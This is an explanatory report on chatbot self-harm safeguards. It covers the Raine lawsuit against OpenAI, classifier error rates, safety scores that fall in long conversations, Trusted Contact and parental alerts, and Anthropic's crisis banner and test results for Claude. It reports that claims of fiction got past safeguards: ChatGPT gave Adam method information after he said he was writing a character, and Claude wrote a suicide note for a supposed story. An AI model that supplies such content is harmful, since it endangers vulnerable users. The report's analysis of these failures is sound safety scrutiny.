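The obvious remedy is to count flags across an account and adjust for how much the person writes. His parents say Adam was sending more than 300 messages a day by April. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, someone who sends 300 of them a day would get about 21 false flags a week, roughly the number the Raines report for April. At the 0.1% rate that the Verily researchers measured for OpenAI's endpoint on ordinary health messages, the same person would get about two. So 20 flags a week could be a strong sign of risk or a weak one, depending on the classifier's error rate for that kind of user. The 23 scores above 90%, combined with repeated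 reports of attempts, would have been a much better reason for a person to review the account.

OpenAI's most important admission was that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but gives an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. A better classifier would not fix this fault in the chatbot, although it might catch the bad answer before the user saw it. OpenAI was also researching how to carry the right response over from one conversation to the next.

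The Raines cite a measurement of the problem from the safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% in tests with several turns. The multi-turn tests may also have used harder requests, so conversation length might not explain the whole difference. Still, a perfect score on single prompts was clearly a poor predictor of how the model would behave with a user like Adam.

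The family accuses OpenAI of hiding this weakness until they sued. In its post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time". It therefore knew before that date, but the phrase does not show whether it knew before Adam died. OpenAI did not name him in the post or concede that the weakness affected his conversations.

### Requests presented as fiction

In March 2025, Adam asked ChatGPT about methods. The amended complaint quotes a reply that offered help with realism if he was asking for a piece of writing, and support if he was asking for himself. When he asked a more specific question, ChatGPT at first resisted and gave him crisis resources. It gave him the information after he said he was working on a character. The Raines argue that ChatGPT had taught him how to get around its safeguards.

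Adam's message could have come from a novelist if read alone, but earlier that month he had told ChatGPT that he often fantasised about killing himself. A rule that a claim of fiction cannot override a recent statement of intent would have resolved the ambiguity, as long as the software applying it had access to the earlier statement. Such a rule would also restrict writers who have been suicidal and want to write about it, though they could still discuss the subject without receiving details of a method.

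### The argument over refusal

The Raines trace ChatGPT's behaviour to changes in OpenAI's written rules. In guidelines from 2022, OpenAI told it to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In the first Model Spec, in May 2024, OpenAI told it to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and "not change or quit the conversation". A revision in February 2025 left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on risky situations.

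The family says OpenAI made these changes to keep people engaged, and that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. His condition was getting worse over the same months, so the rise is weak evidence of the new rules' effect. The February text still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm, and the answers about methods that the Raines describe would have broken every version of the rules. The newer wording does more to explain why ChatGPT continued the conversation after suggesting help than to explain those answers.

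The family wants OpenAI to restore its 2022 refusal rule and calls the company's later changes cosmetic. They read the rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote is narrower. A strict ban would probably have prevented some of the exchanges in the complaint, but it would also turn away people who mention suicide because they want help, some of whom may not ask anyone else. A model can avoid this by refusing to give information about methods while continuing to offer support. OpenAI says it has trained its models to do this since early 2023, though by the family's account that training failed.

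### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the full chat history shows Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI argues that Adam had told ChatGPT he had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he began using it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he described repeatedly reaching out to people in his life.

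The company also accuses Adam of misusing the product. It points to its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm, and to the harmless reasons he gave for his questions. It argues that he also got information elsewhere, including from another AI service.

The 100 referrals and the 377 flags are consistent. Both sides describe a chatbot that recommended help and then continued the conversation. They disagree about whether the recommendation was enough and whether anything ChatGPT did afterwards caused the death. Product liability law weakens the misuse argument, because it generally expects manufacturers to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a suicidal teenager giving a false reason for a question is easy to foresee. The causation argument is stronger, because the family has to show that a different response from ChatGPT would have changed the outcome for someone who had been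 at risk for years.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's answer disturbing. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, he said it failed to address the family's claims, including that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market. The Decoder reports a related accusation that the company released the model despite concerns about its tendency to flatter users.

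The two sides also disagree about the evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI promised to follow the court's decision on what to make public.

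### The cases that followed

Raine is now coordinated with other lawsuits against OpenAI. In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among them. Coordination lets one court handle the questions the cases share, but each family still has to prove its own facts. By 1 December 2026, the number of cases had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, says the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

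Some of the newer suits concern deaths. In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation, Complaint* (2026), Kristie Carrier brings the same seven claims as the Raines over the death of her daughter Alice. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports her allegation that the chatbot's design led to the suicide. Other plaintiffs allege psychological harm to themselves. One of them, Paul Hebert, alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide in 2025, Tech Observer reports. If he is right, a better classifier would not have helped him, because the company already had the warning.

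The suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, raises a different difficulty, because a philosophical discussion can make a particular teenager more hopeless without containing anything that a self-harm classifier is built to detect. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents several plaintiffs, announced this suit and two others in October. Mathias's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT, and that the conversations convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

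If the transcripts are genuine, a complaint can show that a safeguard failed at least once, but not how often safeguards fail. Lawyers pick cases in which the product seems to have done badly and quote the worst exchanges, and a user who called a crisis line on ChatGPT's advice and recovered has no reason to sue. Complaints can also contain careless errors. The Raines' amended complaint dates the same exchange to five days before Adam's death in one passage and to the day before his death in another.

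The small number of suits does not prove that failures are rare, either. OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), but most of them were never at risk, and some bereaved families never see the conversations. Calculating a meaningful failure rate would require independent clinicians to judge the replies in a random sample of conversations with signs of danger, whatever happened afterwards. OpenAI has the conversations and has since published some prevalence figures. In the same update, it asks the public to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is fair, but outsiders cannot check most of those circumstances without OpenAI's records.

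A company's knowledge may matter in court as much as its product's output. OpenAI is asking a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. In a case like Raine, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known if the 377 flags turn out to come from its own logs.

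State governments are suing on different grounds. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued under the state's consumer protection law and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) say the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively presented harmful products as safe. On moderation, the states allege that ChatGPT promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, that users can easily get around some of its guardrails, and that OpenAI tested its models too little before release.

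The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix point out, so they are not eight independent findings. But a deception claim depends less on what caused any one death than on whether the company's statements about safety were true. Measured failure rates, such as the 73.5% for GPT-4o, could therefore become central to these cases. OpenAI has responded that it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

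## ChatGPT's self-harm safeguards after 2025

Adam Raine's family says OpenAI's software detected danger in his conversations with ChatGPT, but the only result was another reply. OpenAI has since retrained ChatGPT for conversations like his and, for some users, added a way to involve another person.

### From a message to a reply

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of suicidal thinking, including indirect ones, in messages such as "I can't see a reason to go on." These signs shape the chatbot's reply. A separate system monitors conversations for cases serious enough to send to a human reviewer.

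ChatGPT may then route the conversation to a different model. When OpenAI introduced routing in September 2025, it sent users in acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. By October, it had retrained GPT-5 Instant, its fast default model, for these conversations. The router then began sending distressed users to that model, even if they were using a reasoning model, according to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*. These conversations should go to the model best trained for a crisis, which may not be the most powerful one. Routing lets OpenAI improve that model without waiting to retrain the others, but it doesn't help users whose distress the router misses.

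ChatGPT's reply follows an approach OpenAI calls safe completion. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the model refuses the unsafe parts of a request and responds cautiously to the rest where it safely can, instead of accepting or refusing the whole request. If a user asks why they feel so hopeless and also asks about a method, ChatGPT should talk about the hopelessness, suggest sources of help and withhold the method. If a user directly asks for instructions, it should refuse and provide local crisis resources (in the United States, a panel with the 988 helpline), according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

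Safe completion takes more judgment than refusal, because the model must identify which part of an answer is dangerous, and that depends on who is asking. A fact that is harmless to a nursing student may be dangerous to someone who described a plan an hour ago. Fiction makes this especially hard. Adam Raine got past ChatGPT's resistance by claiming his requests were for fiction. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. It reported in August 2026 that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

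### How many people are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to 1.2 million people a week, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). ChatGPT has since passed one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share has stayed the same, the figure is now at least 1.5 million people a week.

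The percentage of messages includes hints and thoughts without a plan, while the percentage of users leaves out anyone who only hints. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show how many worrying messages a person at risk typically writes.

Both estimates also depend on how well OpenAI's software detects rare cases. Suppose the 0.15% were a plain count of flagged users, and the software caught 80% of real cases but wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users. The true share would then be about 0.06%, compared with about 0.19% if there were no false flags. An error rate too small to notice in most settings could therefore change the estimate by a factor of three. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

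### How often ChatGPT responds as intended

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, which it calls taxonomies, and had outside clinicians review them. An automated grader then checked ChatGPT's replies against the guides. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with the guides 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. The failure rate therefore fell by about 61%, from 23% to 9%. OpenAI estimated a similar drop of 65% in real conversations.

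OpenAI tested conversations that its models were likely to handle badly, so the 9% doesn't measure how often they fail in everyday use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) divides the self-harm results by type (a system card is the safety report a company publishes with a model). After the update, the share of replies without forbidden content rose from 87.4% to 93.3% in the tests on suicidal intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% in those on instructions, where about one reply in nine still broke the rules.

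Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o, the model Adam used, and found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers in difficult self-harm conversations (n = 630). But across all the mental health topics OpenAI tested, its clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

That limits what any accuracy figure can mean. Imagine that every reply has a correct verdict, and that each clinician independently reaches it with probability q. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

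agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 71% gives a q of about 82%, and agreement of 77% gives about 87%, so a chatbot that never made a mistake would score only 82% to 87% when marked by one of these clinicians. A chatbot that scored 100% would have learned that clinician's personal preferences, and a second clinician would reject roughly a quarter of its answers.

The 91% is therefore a narrower measure than clinical accuracy. It is the share of replies that an automated grader found consistent with OpenAI's guides. A larger panel could average out careless mistakes, but clinicians may also disagree on principle, for instance about how soon to mention a helpline to someone who wants to talk. OpenAI has to choose one approach for its guides, so a competent psychiatrist could still object to a reply that follows them perfectly.

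Some of the agreement is also due to chance. If each clinician approved a random 70% of replies, two clinicians would still agree 58% of the time. Allowing for that, agreement of 71% to 77% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.31 to 0.45, far below the 0.99 in the Verily study. The Verily clinicians had an easier task because they judged whether a simulated message showed a crisis, not whether someone had answered it well.

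Comparisons between two models are more reliable than absolute ratings, because random disagreement among the judges affects both models and tends to hide a difference between them. The clinicians' preference for GPT-5 over GPT-4o is therefore probably real, but how good GPT-5 is in absolute terms is much less certain.

### Safety summaries

Since May 2026, ChatGPT may have a safety summary, a short factual note about signs of danger in a user's earlier chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the note, and ChatGPT uses it only when it is relevant to a serious concern. For example, a user who showed signs of danger one evening might open a new chat the next morning and ask a factual question that would seem ordinary from the new chat alone. With the summary, ChatGPT can withhold a risky detail or ask how the user is.

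These notes are separate from ChatGPT's general memory, which personalises its answers. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, which OpenAI does not specify. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long it should influence replies. ChatGPT could miss a crisis that builds over months if a note expires too soon, or keep treating a recovered user as fragile if it lasts too long.

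OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use context better within a single chat. It tested both changes on conversations it designed to imitate high-risk situations and reported how much the rate of safe responses improved.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | +50% | +16% |
| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | +39% | +52% |

The first row probably owes more to the new training than to the notes, whose purpose is to carry information between conversations.

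All four figures are relative, and OpenAI published no baselines. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. If the figure means that the share of safe responses grew by half, the earlier share was at most 67%, because the new one cannot exceed 100%. ChatGPT would then have failed at least a third of the long self-harm tests before the update and, by the same reasoning, at least 28% of those that ran across several conversations.

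Yet in October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in difficult long conversations. Both results can be true because OpenAI used different test conversations, and scores depend heavily on who chooses them. Outsiders can therefore learn little about the remaining risk from a percentage improvement on an unpublished test.

OpenAI also scored the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because a false note could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless question as risky days later, and the user may not know why. An average of 4.34 could mean that every note scored 4 or 5 or, if the scale starts at 1, that about a sixth of the notes scored 1 and the rest scored 5. OpenAI would need to publish the spread of scores to rule out the second possibility. In ordinary chats, its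 testers found no meaningful user preference between replies written with and without the notes.

### Self-harm scores in 2026

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models' system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), compares them with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The table gives the share of replies that broke no self-harm rules.

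| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Prompts with images | 93.8% | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| Stricter rules for under-18s | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Simulated long conversations | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

OpenAI tested the models alone, without the product's extra safeguards, and at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most use. As before, it chose hard cases.

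The last row shows the most worrying result. In this test, a simulated user keeps pressing the model, and the conversation changes depending on its replies. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in 9.9% of its replies, three times the rate of the model it replaced, and OpenAI calls the increase statistically significant. The company released the model anyway because trials with live users had shown no rise in bad self-harm responses. It promised to investigate the discrepancy.

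Live trials are better evidence about typical conversations, but they can easily miss a change in rare ones. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 500 in every million messages contain any sign of suicidal thoughts. Few of those would come from long, deteriorating conversations like the ones in the test.

The original GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 83.9% on the same test. A May update raised the score to 85.2% and a June update raised it to 96.7%, but more than half of June's gain was gone by August. OpenAI had admitted a year before that long conversations were a weakness, and these results suggest that this weakness can return with any new model.

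OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including those where the danger emerges from context, and refuses fewer harmless ones. The company has also published system cards for its October models (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026) and its November release (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). The August scores should not be treated as results for these newer models.

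As with AILuminate, a curt refusal would pass all four tests in the table. OpenAI released MentalHealthBench in September 2026 as an attempt to measure more than these tests do. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it, and it covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies.

Outside judgments of the version for teenagers are harsher than OpenAI's scores. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested the product and found that it failed in five key areas. That verdict is compatible with a 98.7% rate of compliance with OpenAI's own self-harm rules, because a parent may reasonably expect a product to do more than follow its maker's rules.

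### Trusted Contact and parental alerts

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. Unlike the safeguards described so far, which depend on the chatbot, it can involve another person. An adult user names one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation. Either can end the arrangement at any time.

If the monitoring system then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of specially trained people reviews the case, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives an email, text message or in-app notification. The message gives only the general reason,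 that self-harm came up in a worrying way. It includes a request to check in with the user and a link to expert guidance, but no quotations or transcripts.

Warning the user is considerate, but someone who doesn't want their contact to know can presumably remove that contact while the review is under way. An hour is fast for a human review but may still be too slow for a person in immediate danger, so ChatGPT also has to point them to emergency help straight away.

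The more basic limit is that the user must set up the feature beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that this may be difficult for someone already in crisis. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, sees the advance planning as a strength because people find it easier to reach out when they need help if they have already chosen someone. Both points suggest that OpenAI should offer the feature to people while they are well. It will still be of little help to users who turn to a chatbot because they have no one to choose as a contact.

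Parental alerts were the first of these safeguards. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, OpenAI may notify the parent if there are signs of acute distress. Trained reviewers also check these cases. Parents cannot see the chats by default, and OpenAI (2025) promises to share only the information that parents or emergency responders need.

Parents get no such alert if their teenager never links an account with them. Axios predicted in 2025 that persuading teenagers to link their accounts would be hard. OpenAI also estimates users' ages from signals such as behaviour and moves those it believes are under 18 to the teen version. Adults moved by mistake can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. Age prediction can apply stricter rules to an unlinked teenager, but it cannot identify a parent for OpenAI to contact.

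If 1.2 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning and each review takes five minutes, having people review every case would take 100,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 2,500 people. That estimate leaves out false flags, which would probably outnumber the true ones. A small team can review only a fraction of these cases, so most people who tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans are probably still dealing only with software.

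### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI treats danger to other people differently. The table compares the rules it has announced.

| | Self-harm | Threats to others |
|---|---|---|
| Whose cases may lead to an alert | Adults with a Trusted Contact; teenagers with a linked parent | Any user |
| Whom OpenAI may tell | The contact or the parent | The police |
| Role of the police | No general referral; emergency responders may receive necessary information about a teenager | Referral if reviewers find an imminent and credible risk |
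| What happens to the chat | ChatGPT continues it and offers support | ChatGPT may end it, and OpenAI may suspend or close the account |

OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. Nine months later, it introduced Trusted Contact, which added a friend or relative to the process but did not add police referrals.

The rules on violence have become stricter. Sam Altman apologised in April 2026 to the people of Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town where a mass shooting had taken place. OpenAI had banned an account the previous June without alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Days after the apology, OpenAI published its statement on community safety, which Futurism criticised for not mentioning the town.

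On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Since July OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Without knowing how many cases reviewers considered, or how many referrals led the police to a real threat, nobody can judge whether that is too many or too few. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report on violence in early 2027.

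There is a good argument for treating threats of violence differently from suicide risk. A potential victim of violence usually doesn't know about the threat and cannot ask for help, while a suicidal user can still respond to an offer of support. A police visit may also frighten or humiliate someone in a crisis, and it can lead to serious harm. The main counterargument, which Axios raises in discussing a woman who died after using ChatGPT, is that a human therapist would have had to report that she was a danger to herself. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions before deciding, while OpenAI's reviewers have a transcript, possibly a misleading one, and may not know where the user is. This is a stronger argument for a cautious rule on calling the police than for a ban on calling them.

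### Privacy, false alarms and silence

The privacy objection predates Trusted Contact. After OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that people review some conversations, the German news site heise online asked the company whether it scans every chat, but had no answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. The site also questioned which police force would receive a referral, the one where the user lives or the one where OpenAI is based.

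OpenAI defends Trusted Contact by saying that users choose whether to turn it on and that the contact never sees the chat. This limits what the contact learns, but not what OpenAI's software and reviewers read. OpenAI may still write a safety summary about an adult who declines the feature. The company says it writes these summaries only in rare, high-risk situations and keeps them for a short time. Those limits are sensible, but users can't verify that OpenAI follows them.

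Because so few users are at risk, most automated flags are likely to be false alarms. Human reviewers filter out many of them, but OpenAI concedes that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

The harm from a mistaken alert depends on who receives it. A friend may make an unnecessary phone call, but a parent may be the cause of the teenager's distress, and then even an alert that doesn't quote the chat could make life at home worse. If the chat suggests abuse, reviewers should therefore require stronger evidence before alerting a parent, and another trusted adult or a child protection service might be a better recipient.

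People may also stop talking about suicide if they think someone will find out. They could avoid the subject, use another chatbot, or present their own situation as a story, a kind of conversation that Transluce found models still handle poorly. Much of this objection doesn't apply to adults because Trusted Contact is voluntary, so someone who fears an alert can leave it off and still get support from ChatGPT. The absence of police referrals also weakens the objection.

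Teenagers have less freedom, because a parent may let them use ChatGPT only if their accounts are linked. OpenAI could test whether linking discourages teenagers from mentioning distress by comparing how often they mention it before and after linking, with unlinked teenagers as a control group. If linked teenagers mentioned it less, they might feel better, or they might be talking about it somewhere their parents would not find out.

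## Claude's crisis banner and California's law on companion chatbots

OpenAI may alert a friend or parent when a ChatGPT user seems to be in danger. Anthropic uses a lighter measure that requires no setup. A small classifier scans conversations on its consumer app, Claude.ai, as they happen. If it detects a possible sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the app shows a banner with helplines for the user's country.

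Anthropic described this system in December 2025. The banner lets the user chat with a trained person, call a helpline or look up other local services. ThroughLine maintains the list of helplines, which covers more than 170 countries, and also advised Anthropic on how to respond with empathy to people in crisis. The banner may also offer a safety plan, a short personal guide in which people write down their warning signs, what helps them cope, whom they can contact and how to make their surroundings safer. Koko, a mental health nonprofit, runs the safety plan tool, which takes about five minutes and doesn't require an account.

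The classifier works separately from Claude, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, so the banner can appear even if Claude's reply misses the danger. Users can dismiss the banner, and it doesn't come back for about two hours. Using or ignoring it doesn't affect their account, and Anthropic sends nothing from the conversation to the helplines or to Koko.

Under Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm, a broad range of users can trigger the banner, including those who express distress themselves, want advice on helping someone else, or are reading or writing fiction that centres on suicide. The protocol describes no alert to a friend, a relative or the police. If another user or an outside party reports a concern, Anthropic has internal procedures for judging how specific and imminent the risk is.

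### Why the trigger can be so broad

A formula generalises the earlier comparison between a helpline banner and a police visit. Suppose a banner does an amount of good B for a person at risk and causes an annoyance C to anyone else. If a user has a probability p of being at risk, showing the banner is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

If the banner helps someone at risk 1,000 times as much as it annoys someone who isn't, the app should show it to anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being at risk. If a mistaken police visit does half as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold for a visit is about 33%. Both ratios are invented. Anthropic gives the same reasoning without numbers, saying it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does.

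With a broad trigger, the classifier also doesn't have to distinguish a novelist from a person who only claims to be one. A real novelist can dismiss the banner in a second, and someone using a character to talk about themselves sees a helpline number. A user worried about a friend benefits too, because helplines also advise people who are concerned about somebody else.

The two-hour gap keeps users from seeing the banner so often that they ignore it, but it can also keep the banner from appearing when someone needs it. A user might ask for help with a sad scene in a story at 8:00, dismiss the banner, and write at 8:40 that the story is really about him. The app would not show another banner until about 10:00, so he would depend on Claude's reply to point him to help. Anthropic could reduce this risk by having the app show the banner sooner after a much more serious signal.

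The banner is easy to provide partly because it does so little. It doesn't block a harmful answer or improve a clumsy one, so what happens to a user in crisis still depends mostly on how well Claude replies.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic shapes those replies through training and the system prompt on Claude.ai. For the figures it published in December 2025, it tested the models without the system prompt to see how they behave by default. Some tests used single messages, which ranged from clearly dangerous requests to harmless ones, such as a question about research on suicide prevention. Other tests used whole conversations and checked, for example, whether Claude asked what the user meant and offered resources without being overbearing.

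In the hardest test, Anthropic had a newer model continue, from the middle, real conversations about mental health struggles that users had shared through the app's feedback button. Older versions of Claude had written the earlier replies, sometimes badly. A model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already, so this tests whether the newer model can change course.

| Test (December 2025) | Opus 4.1 (older) | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
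|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message, clear risk: appropriate replies | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| One message, harmless: refusals | 0% | 0.075% | 0.075% | 0% |
| Several turns: appropriate | 56% | 86% | 78% | not given |
| Continuing an older model's conversation: appropriate | 36% | 91% | 73% | not given |

These models refused fewer than one harmless request in a thousand, so their high scores didn't come from refusing to discuss suicide at all. Anthropic also tested ambiguous messages, such as indirect expressions of distress, but published no score for them. This is unfortunate, because those are the cases where a banner or a good reply matters most and where experts are most likely to disagree.

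Opus 4.5 responded inappropriately to about one in 70 single messages and in about one in seven longer conversations. OpenAI's results for GPT-4o fell similarly in tests with several turns. Anthropic's longer tests also required more than avoiding harm, so a conversation rated "inappropriate" may have been unhelpful rather than harmful.

Those models are now several generations old. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, handled 94% of the longer self-harm conversations appropriately, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of the model's system card. The drop from 86% for Opus 4.5 to 64% for the newer Opus 4.6 more likely reflects a change in grading than a sharp decline in performance. The summary links the April results to updated automated graders, which checked whether the model referred users to crisis services and how it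 treated its own role as an AI. The December and April figures therefore don't form a single trend.

Progress has been uneven since then. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on Claude.ai. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 sometimes gave longer and more detailed replies than it should in conversations about harm reduction (making a dangerous behaviour less dangerous without demanding that the person stop). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from 22 September, rates that model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. The company has since released two more models, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the older results should not be assumed to apply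 to them.

The June repair shows how much can depend on the product around a model. Anthropic can change a system prompt in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes far longer. But the prompt protects only people who use Claude.ai. Other companies build Claude into their products with their own instructions. Their users don't get Anthropic's prompt or banner, so they have similar protections only if those companies provide them.

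Transluce had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare the consumer apps with the bare models that developers use. It found that, apart from the banners, the apps were not generally safer. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, because a prompt written to fix a particular fault can do so without raising the average across 14 kinds of behaviour. But Anthropic chose both the fix and the test of it, so Transluce's broader comparison is a useful check.

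### What outsiders found

The most detailed outside review of Claude as a product is *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a child safety group. Its testers used accounts representing teenagers aged 13 to 17, registered with false ages because Claude.ai is for adults only. They tested Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from January to 25 February 2026, and tried no tricks more sophisticated than a typical teenager might use.

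Claude did well when the danger was explicit. It offered crisis resources, including a way to call or text the 988 helpline from within the app, and didn't give way when testers pushed back or changed the subject. When one tester described symptoms of serious psychosis and refused to get help, Claude named the problem and made clear that it would not carry on as if nothing were wrong. It also took into account earlier signs of distress in the same chat when a later question looked innocent by itself.

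That caution often disappeared in a new chat. When testers who had shown clear signs of suicidal thoughts asked about harmful substances, Claude refused. When they asked again in a new chat, it gave a detailed answer, even though its memory feature carried other information across. ChatGPT's safety summaries, introduced three months after the testing ended, are meant to close this gap. Claude was also less cautious when a request was presented as fiction, and it wrote a realistic suicide note for a supposed story.

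In other cases, Claude gave a warning and then undermined it. When a tester asked how to hide scars, it gave detailed advice and only afterward asked whether the scars came from self-harm.

Common Sense Media rated Claude a moderate risk overall and advised teenagers not to use it for mental health advice or emotional support. But nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* from November 2026.

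Anthropic requires Claude users to confirm that they are 18 or over. If someone mentions being younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic closes it once it has confirmed the user's age. The testers found that Claude kept talking to them despite strong evidence that they were teenagers. Both may be true, because Anthropic can review an account after the conversation has ended. Closing the account then might not help a teenager in trouble, who would already have had the conversation.

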